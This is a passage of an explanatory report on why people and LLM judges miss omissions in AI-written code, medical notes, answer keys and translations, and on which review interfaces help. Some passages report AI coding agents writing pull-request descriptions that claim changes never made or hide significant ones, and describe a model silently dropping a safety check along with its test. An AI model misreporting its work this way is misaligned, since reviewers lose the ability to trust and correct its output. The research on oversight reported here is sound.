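| None (broken sensor) | Refuses and reports a fault | Starts the pump |

An engineer who reads only the new function would have to think of a broken sensor unprompted. A side-by-side comparison shows four old lines replaced by two new ones. Two of the old lines reappear with the new name, so the engineer has to match old lines to new ones to find the two that are missing, then work out which input would produce a different result. The missing lines would be much harder to spot in a rewrite that added 60 unnecessary lines.

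Running tests at 45 °C and 70 °C wouldn't help, since both versions pass. If the original tests had included one for a broken sensor and the model had deleted it too, the test report would still show no failures. The engineer would have to compare the list of tests as well as the code.

### What code reviewers miss

Bugs in ordinary software often come from missing code. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of tools that use test results to find the lines that cause a bug, reports that 30% of the real faults in one widely used collection involved omitted code. Such faults are generally difficult for these tools to locate because there is no faulty line to find.

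The most useful evidence about people comes from an experiment in which every reviewer saw code that was missing a check on what users entered. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of a program for managing employees' holidays. One version put the unchecked text straight into a database query, which allows SQL injection, a textbook attack in which the attacker inserts their own commands. The other version accepted a negative number that benefited the user.

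Reviewers were far more likely to notice the problem in the first version. Both versions lacked the same kind of check, but the first contained a database query, a visible pattern that developers have learned to distrust. This fits the theory that people notice omissions more easily when something on the page reminds them of what is missing. But SQL injection is also much better known than the other flaw, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a visible clue from that of familiarity.

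After the review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Some then found it, so participants had missed it partly because they weren't looking for security flaws. But 60 of the 146 (41%) still didn't find it.

The researchers also planted an ordinary logic error in the same code, to test whether participants were making an effort. Comparing the catch rates for that error and the missing check wouldn't settle whether omissions are harder to catch, because there was only one example of each. *First Come First Served* (2022), another code-review experiment, likewise planted one missing statement and one mishandled special case. It is most useful here because it recorded which files were on each reviewer's screen, which can separate reviewers who never looked at the faulty code from those who looked and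 saw nothing wrong.

Records of real reviews are less suitable for calculating catch rates. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 516 reviews of Google's Chromium OS that caught a security defect, and 239 defects that had escaped review. The 68% catch rate these counts suggest is unreliable, because the researchers found the first group by searching reviews for keywords and the second by searching a database of known bugs. Neither group includes defects that nobody has discovered, and if missing checks are harder to notice than other defects, they are the most likely to be left out.

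Omissions in code also vary in how visible they are. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), which tests automated reviewers, deletes three kinds of code:

- an import, meaning a line that loads other code the program needs
- the working part of a function whose outer shell remains
- a branch that handles one particular case, while the rest still runs

A missing import usually stops the program as soon as it needs the imported code, so reviewers can often find the omission by running the program. A missing branch may cause no trouble until the case it should handle arises, such as a broken sensor. A single catch rate for "missing code" would therefore depend heavily on which kind of omission the researchers had planted.

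### AI-written pull requests

Programmers usually propose changes to a shared project in a pull request, which combines the new code with a description of what it does. AI coding agents now write both. Reviewers learn from the description what to expect, so they may give less attention to a change that it leaves out.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five agents in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7%. The real share may be higher, because their method found only 55% of the mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. Among 432 partial or serious mismatches, the most common type was a description of changes the agent hadn't made (45.4%). In another 22.0%, the description left out significant changes.

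Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. This gap may be a poor measure of how well reviewers notice mismatches, because more than half of the mismatched requests came from one agent, GitHub Copilot, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Most of Copilot's mismatched requests described changes that weren't there, and reviewers can reject an empty request without reading carefully. The researchers advise reviewers to start by checking that the request contains any code.

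Across the other four agents, requests with a mismatch were still accepted less often than those without (about 62% against 82%, calculated from the published rates). The researchers also found a link between mismatches and rejection after allowing for the agent, task type and size of change. But a reviewer may have rejected a request because the code was bad, without noticing that the description was wrong too. Mismatched requests received slightly fewer comments than others, which gives no sign that reviewers were pointing out the mismatches.

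Descriptions that leave out changes are the type of mismatch closest to silent edits, and they were the most common type for three of the agents, Cursor, Devin and OpenAI Codex. Acceptance rates for these agents give conflicting evidence about whether reviewers notice. Projects accepted Cursor's mismatched requests nearly as often as its others (68% against 73%), which may mean that reviewers didn't notice the mismatches or didn't mind them. The difference was much larger for Codex (63% against 87%) and in between for Devin (45% against 58%). The Codex result deserves more weight because it covers 128 mismatched requests, compared with 31 for Cursor and 11 for Devin.

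No study in this group added faulty lines to AI-written code, also left out requirements, and counted how many of each kind of error people caught. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how developers handle AI-written pull requests, lists controlled research on reviewers' automation bias and fatigue as future work.

Counts of known problems can't show how often people miss omissions. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), which draws on project histories, conversations with AI tools and interviews with developers, records 87 syntax and type errors and 50 cases where the code lacked some of the required functions. Syntax errors stop a program from running, so developers will find nearly all of them. They find a missing function only when somebody needs it or remembers asking for it, so the count of 50 probably covers a smaller share of the actual cases.

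The same study advises developers to check that each new version still meets the earlier requirements. Comparing it with the previous version isn't enough. If the model dropped the broken-sensor check three versions ago, both versions lack it, so comparing them won't show that it was removed. The engineer would have to go back to the first version, or to the message that asked for the check.

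## What automated reviewers catch and miss

People miss so many flaws that organisations often add an LLM judge, a second language model that reviews the output of the first. When the judge misses a flaw, the human reviewer may miss it too, because people may read a draft less carefully once the judge has passed it. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students did worse when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software. In most tests, LLM judges are far worse at finding missing content than wrong content, so they are most likely to give false reassurance about omissions.

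### Comparing two versions of a text

Language models can miss cuts even when they have both versions of a text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy that lacked about a tenth of its lines, and asked for the missing lines. An ordinary file-comparison program would have found all of them. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes. Models were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of missing lines a model named with the share of its answers that were right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and none scored more than 40% on code.

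Three of the models also looked for lines from Harry Potter books that the researchers had inserted into the poems and code. They scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86% on the code. This comparison probably exaggerates how much easier additions are to detect than cuts, because a Harry Potter line stands out in code even to a reader who has never seen the original.

A test with placeholders is more convincing. Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" at each gap, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 67% to 83% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%. Their explanation is that attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each part of its input to the others, can pick out an added line but has nothing to pick out when a line is deleted. The improvement fits this explanation, although placeholders would help a human reader too. A judge can't use them in practice,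 because whoever inserted them would already need to know what was missing.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably compare texts better. But *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found a similar weakness in nine newer models, using 452 pictures with an essential part edited out. GPT-6.1 Sol recognised the absence in 47% of the pictures, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 54% and the best model in 70%, compared with 98% for people. Each model was right about at least 94% of the unedited pictures. Results from pictures are only indirect evidence about documents, though.

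### Missing entries in an answer key

Chen and colleagues tested how models review answer keys without an original for comparison. They gave models 240 keys, each a list of words that share a particular meaning. They had added two wrong words to one version of each key and removed two correct words from another. The third version had no errors. The reviewing model could add or remove words.

| Reviewer (size in billions of parameters) | Planted additions caught | Planted omissions caught | Needless additions per sound key |
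|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model found more of the missing words, but it also proposed about five times as many additions to keys that needed none. Some of those additions may have been good answers, because the dictionary the keys are based on leaves out some synonyms.

To remove that doubt, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 lists of 15 words with a mechanical rule, such as "has at least eight letters", and a key naming the words that met it. GPT-5.1 only had to scan the list to find an omission. It caught 94% of the planted additions and 64% of the planted omissions, but it also suggested removing something from 64% of the correct keys and adding something to 54% of them. Subtracting those false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the margin of error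 for omissions includes zero. The subtraction slightly understates GPT-5.1's performance, because any needless addition counts as a false alarm while a catch requires the exact word that was missing. Still, anyone using its suggestions would have to check them all.

Repeated review can therefore make a document look better without making it more complete. Suppose an answer key has eight of the ten correct answers and two wrong ones. A reviewer that finds only visible errors will delete the two wrong answers but won't add the two missing ones. Chen and colleagues report this pattern in a production system with 43,227 scored items, where omissions from the keys outnumbered wrong inclusions ten to one. That count relies on an LLM judge, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments.

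### Eight ways to ask about a medical note

In the most detailed test of LLM judges on omissions, Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes. One note in each pair matched the facts in the consultation transcript, and the other was a copy with a single flaw. The flaw was an omission in 298 pairs and added or altered content in 202. The main results cover 495 pairs, excluding five whose consultations had been used in an earlier experiment.

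The judge, a GPT-family model, read the transcript and one note at a time. The researchers tested eight designs by varying three things: whether they asked only if the note was faithful to the transcript or also if it was complete, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and whether they used one answer or combined eight.

They scored each design on *paired discrimination*, which is how often the judge rated the flawed note below its sound twin, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four of them show the pattern:

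| What the judge was asked | Added or altered content (paired) | Omissions (paired) | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful? Yes/no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.04 |
| Faithful and complete? Yes/no, eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.27 |
| Faithful and complete? Score, once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% | −0.09 |
| Faithful and complete? Score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.13 |

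The d' values, calculated from the flag rates, are close to zero, so these judges could hardly tell whether a given note was incomplete. The design in the bottom row did much better on the wrong statements in *MEDEC*, catching 51% at a 10% false-alarm rate. Its d' there was about 1.3, between the 1.7 and 1.1 of the two physicians who read texts from that collection. Physicians in Biro's experiment missed omissions and wrong statements about equally often, but the experiment used too few drafts to rule out that people are also worse at catching omissions.

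### Why better prompts, votes and optimisers didn't fix it

Asking about completeness made the judge flag more notes of every kind. With a single yes-or-no question, it raised the catch rate from 9.6% to 40.3% and the false-alarm rate from 8.9% to 31.8%. Asking for a score made the judge flag fewer notes of every kind. Combining eight answers smooths out random variation but can't add information missing from all eight. It improved paired discrimination on omissions by an average of 0.036.

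One change of wording did help. The study took place at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and the instructions for its production judge stated that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line made no improvement. Replacing it with an explicit instruction to report omissions raised the catch rate from 13.1% (with the line deleted) to 25.6%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 12.1%, or about one in eight sound notes. The judge still missed about three quarters of the omissions.

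The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. In the main trial, GEPA used 20 consultations to choose between prompts, and the two winning prompts improved paired discrimination by 5.2 and 7.3 points on those 20. On 47 consultations that GEPA had never used, the changes were −2.3 and +0.4 points, neither distinguishable from zero, so GEPA had mostly picked prompts that happened to suit the small sample.

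A restriction on the judge may also have hidden the value of GEPA's best prompt. During an earlier search, GEPA had written a prompt that told the judge to list the important facts in the transcript and then look for each one. But the judge had to answer without reasoning first, so it couldn't follow the instruction.

Research on a different task supports the finding that prompts mostly change how readily models flag problems. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, had three models judge whether chatbots' answers to patients left out anything important. A judge's chance of scoring a random complete answer above a random incomplete one was between 0.49 and 0.66. Worked examples and more detailed scoring guides made the models flag more answers but didn't improve that figure. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least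 90% of all the answers.

In DeLucia and colleagues' study, even when a model judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed about the reason only 24.6% of the time. For one answer, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the model flagged a lack of warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Part of this is ordinary disagreement about what matters, since these judges had no transcript to check the answers against. The study also didn't test wrong content, so its results can't show that omissions are harder to catch than errors.

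### Listing the facts and checking each one

What worked better was to stop asking whether anything was missing. Fox and colleagues replaced that question with a series of smaller ones about named facts:

1. A model reads the transcript, without the note, and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
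3. The judge receives the note and the numbered facts, without their grades, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. A further check looks for the facts marked absent, and can restore one only by quoting the words in the note that state it.
5. The software flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

For the pump note, the list would include the test result, the suspected wear, the need for a new seal above 60 °C and the two-week delivery time. The judge would only have to check whether the shortened note gives the 60 °C limit. The engineer would get a warning that the limit is missing, instead of a low score for the whole note.

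On the 47 consultations set aside for testing, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions. Flagging notes that contained too small a share of the facts caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. One missing fact in a list of 38 barely changes that share, which averaged 95.3% in sound notes and 92.9% in notes with an omission.

On the full set, the five-step method caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound notes. A cheaper version uses a single prompt, the one GEPA had written, but lets the model reason and flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. It caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes. The two have almost the same d' (1.24 and 1.20), so the single prompt catches more mainly because it flags notes more readily. It costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the five-step method, but it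 gives only a score, so the reviewer still has to find the omission.

Both methods leave most omissions in place. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes have one:

| Judge | Flawed notes flagged | Sound notes flagged | Share of passed notes with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 17 | 52 | 19.7% |
| Five-step method | 49 | 22 | 16.2% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 74 | 50 | 14.4% |

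The share is 20% before any review. A pass from even the best of these judges is therefore weak evidence that a note is complete, and a doctor who checks less carefully because of it could easily miss more omissions than the judge caught.

When the researchers gave the ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of their method, which gives a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79. Most of the improvement therefore came from judging each fact separately rather than from having the list. A human checklist might work the same way, with most of the benefit coming from ticking each line.

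The five-step method also misses some errors, because it only checks whether the transcript's facts appear in the note, and an invented finding doesn't remove any of them. Its paired discrimination on added or altered content was just 0.66, so anyone using it would need another judge for overt errors. The single prompt, which tells the model to compare the texts in both directions, scored 0.98.

These results warrant caution because the five-step method is Composo's own design, and the researchers built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts in much the same way, which could favour the method. However, a deliberately crude fact-checking method, with its own prompts and a different model listing the facts, ordered the omission pairs about as well. A physician who didn't know which system gave which verdict sided with the five-step method in all ten disagreements with the ordinary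 judge, but that physician is also a co-author. The same physician graded ten of the facts that had triggered flags and at first agreed that only one was critical, though all ten mattered clinically. Fox and colleagues disclose their commercial interest and have released the benchmark, prompts and most of the judgments, so others can repeat the work.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

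Neither method can detect that a model has cut a fact from its main place in a note if the note still mentions it elsewhere. Suppose a longer pump report gives the 60 °C limit under "Operating instructions" and again under "Reasons for repair". If a model cuts the first mention, a judge that searches the report for the limit will still find it. The main set had 57 such omissions. The five-step method flagged none of them, and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce. The single prompt caught 53% of the omissions that removed a fact completely.

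It is debatable whether this is a failure, because a person who reads the whole note can still find the information. But in 55 of the 61 cases in the full collection, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A nurse who opens only the allergy section won't see an allergy mentioned only in the plan. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, which would treat the fact as misplaced, but they haven't tested this.

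### More reasoning and a different model

Letting the ordinary judge reason before answering raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. This closed about half the gap with the simpler fact-by-fact method, which scored 0.79 without reasoning in the checking step. A prompt the researchers wrote by hand to find omissions gained almost nothing. No amount of reasoning they tried helped with facts that still appeared elsewhere.

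Chen and colleagues found a larger effect on a simpler task. When asked to list every word that met a mechanical rule, GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.67 without reasoning and 0.98 with it. Reasoning probably lets a model go through the words one at a time, as the list-then-check method makes it do.

The choice of model mattered more than Fox and colleagues' headline suggests. They repeated two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was also worse at detecting omissions than other flaws (0.68 against 0.96 on the better design), but with an ordinary prompt it caught 19.9% of notes with an omission at a 2.1% false-alarm rate. That is a d' of about 1.2, as good as the GPT-family judge achieved with either special method. Gemini can't run with reasoning fully switched off, which may account for some of the difference. On the consultations set aside for testing, the fact-by-fact check with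 Gemini caught 22.1% of omissions, compared with 16.5% for Gemini's ordinary judgment at the same false-alarm rate. The method therefore still helped Gemini, but by much less than it helped the GPT-family judge.

### Thresholds on real notes

The researchers measured all these false-alarm rates on notes they had repaired until they were nearly complete. They also ran the judges on 261 notes from three commercial products. Their companion audit had verified an omission in 87 of those notes and cleared the other 174.

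| Judge | Caught | False alarms | d' on real notes | d' on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 29.9% | 9.8% | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Five-step method | 51.7% | 22.4% | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 85.1% | 44.2% | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Single prompt, stricter threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% | 1.16 | – |

The original thresholds failed for both special methods because real notes leave out many small things. The five-step method marked about twice as many facts as absent per note, and nearly half the cleared notes scored below 10 with the single prompt. Some of those false alarms are probably real omissions that the audit missed.

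The d' values suggest that the single prompt could still tell good notes from bad and only needed a new threshold, but that the five-step method lost its advantage over the ordinary judge. The sample of 87 flawed notes is too small to be sure of either conclusion. The five-step method did keep its most useful feature, which is that it identifies the specific fact at issue. For 34 of the 45 flawed notes it flagged, its warning named the same fact the audit had found, judging by a comparison of the wording.

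*OmitEHR* gives clinicians a ranked list of the most likely omissions instead of applying a pass-or-fail threshold. It trains a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's records a clinician would include in the summary. For each new AI-written summary, it selects the 100 sentences most worth including and uses a language model to identify which ones the summary doesn't cover. The trained model replaces most of the language model's work, so checking a summary costs 3 to 13 cents.

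In the clinicians' review of 25 summaries, at least one of the two reviewers confirmed an average of 5.6 of the software's top ten suggestions, compared with 3.3 for a system that used a language model to judge importance as well. The study didn't count the omissions that never reached the top ten. Because the software is trained on past summaries, it will also learn to treat information as unimportant if clinicians habitually leave it out.

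## Interfaces that mark suspect passages or slow the reader

Some review screens colour doubtful words. Others show a score, a written criticism or a warning, or make readers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Most of these designs direct attention to text in the draft, so they should help more with visible errors than with omissions. They could make omissions harder to catch if people check the marked passages and trust the rest.

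### Coloured words

Highlighting software marks the words most likely to be wrong. It may use a model trained on errors that people have marked, or measure the drafting model's uncertainty about each word. Either method might highlight "is" in "the shaft seal is worn", but neither can highlight the missing 60 °C limit, because the draft has no words there to mark.

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on 24 professional translators, in four groups of six, who were correcting machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. One group saw no highlights, one saw highlights from a trained error detector, and one saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty. The last group saw highlights on the words that at least two of three other translators had changed, which approximates the best possible tool.

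In one study, researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed statements and wrong numbers. Translators who saw suspect passages highlighted corrected 16–20% more of these errors than translators who didn't. This is limited evidence, because the six translators without highlights made only 78 decisions about planted errors in total. The planted errors changed words and figures on the page, so the result doesn't cover omissions.

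Many highlights looked like false alarms. Translators left 63–80% of the highlighted characters unchanged, although this overstates the share of false alarms, because when a translator fixes one letter in a highlighted word, the other letters still count as unchanged. Highlights had no consistent effect on speed. Compared with their own later work without highlights, two thirds of the translators were slower on medical texts (up to twice as slow), and two thirds were faster on social media posts (up to three times as fast).

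Most of the translators thought the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one called them "more of an eye distraction". Some noticed errors that weren't highlighted, so they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence. Between 47% and 79% of the characters the translators changed were outside the highlights, so these professionals were still reading the unmarked text.

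Highlights can also mark support for an answer instead of doubt. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlighted the facts in each question that it had used in its answer, and 63 students judged whether the answers were right. They recognised 84.5% of correct answers with highlights, compared with 78.8% without. But they caught only 54.8% of wrong answers with highlights, fewer than without. The highlights seem to have made students more willing to accept any answer.

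### Scores and back-translations

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who couldn't read Chinese whether they would give patients discharge instructions machine-translated from English into Chinese. All of them first judged 28 sentences without help. Then 30 saw a label from quality-scoring software that rated how much of the meaning the translation had kept. The other 35 saw a back-translation, the Chinese turned back into English by the same translation software.

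The labels improved decisions more overall. On a measure that adds points for confident correct decisions and subtracts them for confident mistakes, physicians with labels rose from 11.2 to 19.6, while physicians with back-translations barely moved (7.9 to 8.6). But back-translations were much better at exposing dangerous errors, as in these examples:

| Instruction to the patient | Risk from the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality label |
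|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Take two antibiotics at these doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Restart these seizure medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

The software's quality labels were too favorable. Bilingual physicians judged that nine of the 28 translations carried at least a moderate risk of harm. The software gave only two of those nine its worst label. It labelled five as keeping most of the original's meaning and two as consistent with the original.

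Physicians with back-translations may have caught some of the extra errors because they were more suspicious rather than because they judged better, since they did worse than the other group on good translations. They also had little confidence in the tool, rating it 1.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.6 for the quality labels.

In principle, back-translation can also reveal omissions. If the Chinese translation leaves out a dose, the English back-translation should lack it too, and the physician can compare it with the original. But the second translation can introduce new errors or hide errors in the first. Mehandru and colleagues didn't report separate results for omissions.

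### Written critiques and evidence

A written critique explains what is wrong as well as where. The best-known early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI researchers built from GPT-4 to review code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It quoted lines of the code and commented on each. To create training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, described them, and then rated critiques of the altered code. The researchers rewarded the model for critiques like those the contractors rated highly.

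CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. But it also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but had fewer false bug reports and trivial complaints. These contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones.

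OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who read the critique gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so for 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison exaggerates how much the critiques helped people notice problems, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. CriticGPT also attached its comments to quotations from the answer, a format better suited to pointing out a wrong line than a missing requirement.

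Later work at Google DeepMind suggests that people do better when the assistant doesn't show them its opinion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking raters to mark 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and a majority vote of people working alone judged 80.6% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were more accurate, at 71.3% against 60.5%.

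The researchers had people rate those harder sentences with different kinds of help. Showing the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation made people rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped them when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when the AI rated the easier sentences and people with this evidence rated the harder ones, compared with 89.3% when people rated the harder ones without the evidence.

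As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. A design that works in an hour-long experiment may therefore do little for someone who reviews drafts every day.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) cites studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help people and AI do better together only when they let the person check the answer. By that standard, the inspector's original sentence is a better explanation than "the seal is worn because the pump is old," because the reader can check the AI's answer against it.

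None of this research on critiques, evidence and explanations gives a separate catch rate for omissions.

### Warnings and answering first

The cheapest intervention is a general warning. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in two pictures. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, chosen so that good and bad advice were equally common, and answered again. One group saw plain advice, and the others saw one of three changes to it:

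- a warning to verify the information, because the model might not know the whole context
- red or pink highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability
- an argument for the answer that didn't state the answer itself

None of these changes made final answers significantly more accurate. On the logic questions, advice raised accuracy from 36.0% to 46.1% across all the groups. Accuracy would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Only the warning improved people's ability to follow good advice more often than bad, and only on the logic questions. The researchers caution that people who see the same warning every day may learn to ignore it.

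Labelling content as AI-generated is another way to warn readers. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of people reviewing Python code, some of it labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers took longer because of the label but did not scrutinise the code more closely.

Every participant in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* had to answer before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helps. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration has a similar rule for radiologists, who must interpret a digital mammogram before they see the software's marks. They also must not dismiss a suspicious area because the software left it unmarked. Most marks are false alarms, and in one study radiologists rejected 97.4% of them.

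People who read before seeing the software's marks can find what it misses, then use the marks as a second check. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* tested this order with chest X-rays. Readers missed 117 lesions on their own and accepted 78 of them (67%) once the software had marked them. They accepted 74% of the marks on distinct lesions but only 55% on subtle ones, where they presumably needed the most help. At least one reader found 12 of the 13 lesions that the software missed.

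The rule of reading first without the marks hasn't guaranteed good results in ordinary practice. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients in which the older marking software gave no benefit and radiologists using it caught fewer cancers. Some may have read less carefully the first time because they knew they would see the marks afterward.

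For AI drafts, committing first could mean listing what a summary should contain before reading it, but none of these experiments tested that.

### The Accenture experiment

In one field experiment, researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture marked omissions as well as errors. Gosline, Zhang and colleagues published the results as *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Four of the seven authors worked for Accenture. One of them, Chakraborty (2024), reports in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* that the experiment had 140 participants, all research professionals at the company.

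Each participant had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, a familiar task. They received text from ChatGPT along with the prompts that had produced it. They could use as much of the text as they liked and consult any source. The researchers told them that the coloured marks came from a tool that Accenture might build:

| Mark | Meaning | Full highlighting | Errors and omissions only | No highlighting |
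|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Matches the prompt, company databases or public sources | Yes | No | No |
| Orange | Possibly untrue | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blue, in a list below the text | In the prompt but missing from the output | Yes | Yes | No |

Participants without highlighting missed 31% more errors in the first summary and 10% more in the second than those with marks for errors. The article doesn't give the underlying catch rates, so it's impossible to say whether these gaps are large. The results for omissions are clearer:

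| Condition | Omissions detected | Extra time, first summary | Extra time, second summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 17% | – | – |
| Errors and omissions only | 54% | Not statistically significant | Not statistically significant |
| Full highlighting | 48% | 43% | 61% |

The purple marks did not visibly help with omissions. They may also explain the extra time, since participants who saw them had more to look at. Marking only errors and omissions may still have added some time. The difference was not significant, but each group had fewer than 50 people and their times probably varied a lot.

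Naming the missing items about tripled the share of omissions that people detected. But nearly half still went undetected, even though the tool was supposed to list them below the text. Some participants may have seen a listed item and decided that the summary didn't need it.

These omissions were also unusually easy to identify because the missing information was in the prompt, so a tool could find it by comparing the prompt with the output. A fact missing from both would never appear in the blue list. The researchers also had no working tool, and produced the marks with a mixture of algorithms and human work. Real software would mark less accurately, so 54% is probably optimistic for a product built this way.

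Participants in all three groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they were now more aware of the errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Stackpole quotes Gosline as saying that this suggests overconfidence, but equal ratings alone don't show that. Participants who had seen the marks may have relied on them without learning anything about errors in general. To show overconfidence, the researchers would need to compare each person's estimate of how many errors they caught with the actual number.

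The researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked, but the MIT Sloan Management Review article gives no separate catch rate for them. A lower rate among participants with highlighting than among those without it would be direct evidence that marks make people neglect the rest of the text.

### What happens to unmarked text

Spell-checkers provide some of the clearest evidence of neglect. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, 33 undergraduates proofread a one-page business letter, about half of them with Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar marks. Without the marks, students with higher verbal test scores made an average of 5 errors and those with lower scores 12.3. With the marks, the averages were 16 and 17, so the stronger students lost nearly all their advantage.

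Dennis Galletta's team wrote the letter to include errors that Word marked, errors it missed, and correct passages it wrongly marked. In a larger sample that also included graduate students, the marks helped people fix the errors Word had found. But people also accepted wrong corrections, and the stronger readers left about twice as many unmarked errors in the letter with the software on as with it off.

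The closest equivalent for AI reviews is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), in which 29 professional developers looked for planted flaws in short programs. They reviewed some programs on their own and others starting from a ChatGPT review, which identified 42% of the flaws on average. The developers found a median of 50% of the flaws in both conditions.

If developers had kept ChatGPT's correct findings and searched for the remaining flaws as well as they did alone, they would have found about

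*42% + (0.50 × 58%) = 71%*

This estimate is too high because ChatGPT probably found the easier flaws, so the rest would have been harder for people too, and because the calculation mixes an average with a median. But reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review tended to comment on the lines it had already mentioned. Together, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers working alone, which is consistent with their searching the unmarked code less.

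The AI review didn't save time either. Developers took 56 minutes on average with it and 42 minutes without it, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a third condition, developers who received a review listing every planted flaw still took 57 minutes.

The researchers recommend showing the AI's review only after people have finished their own, but this may be unpopular. In a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, reported in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers mostly preferred to have the AI's review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that some developers worried about automated reviews missing critical problems, which is a good reason to keep checking the code after reading one.

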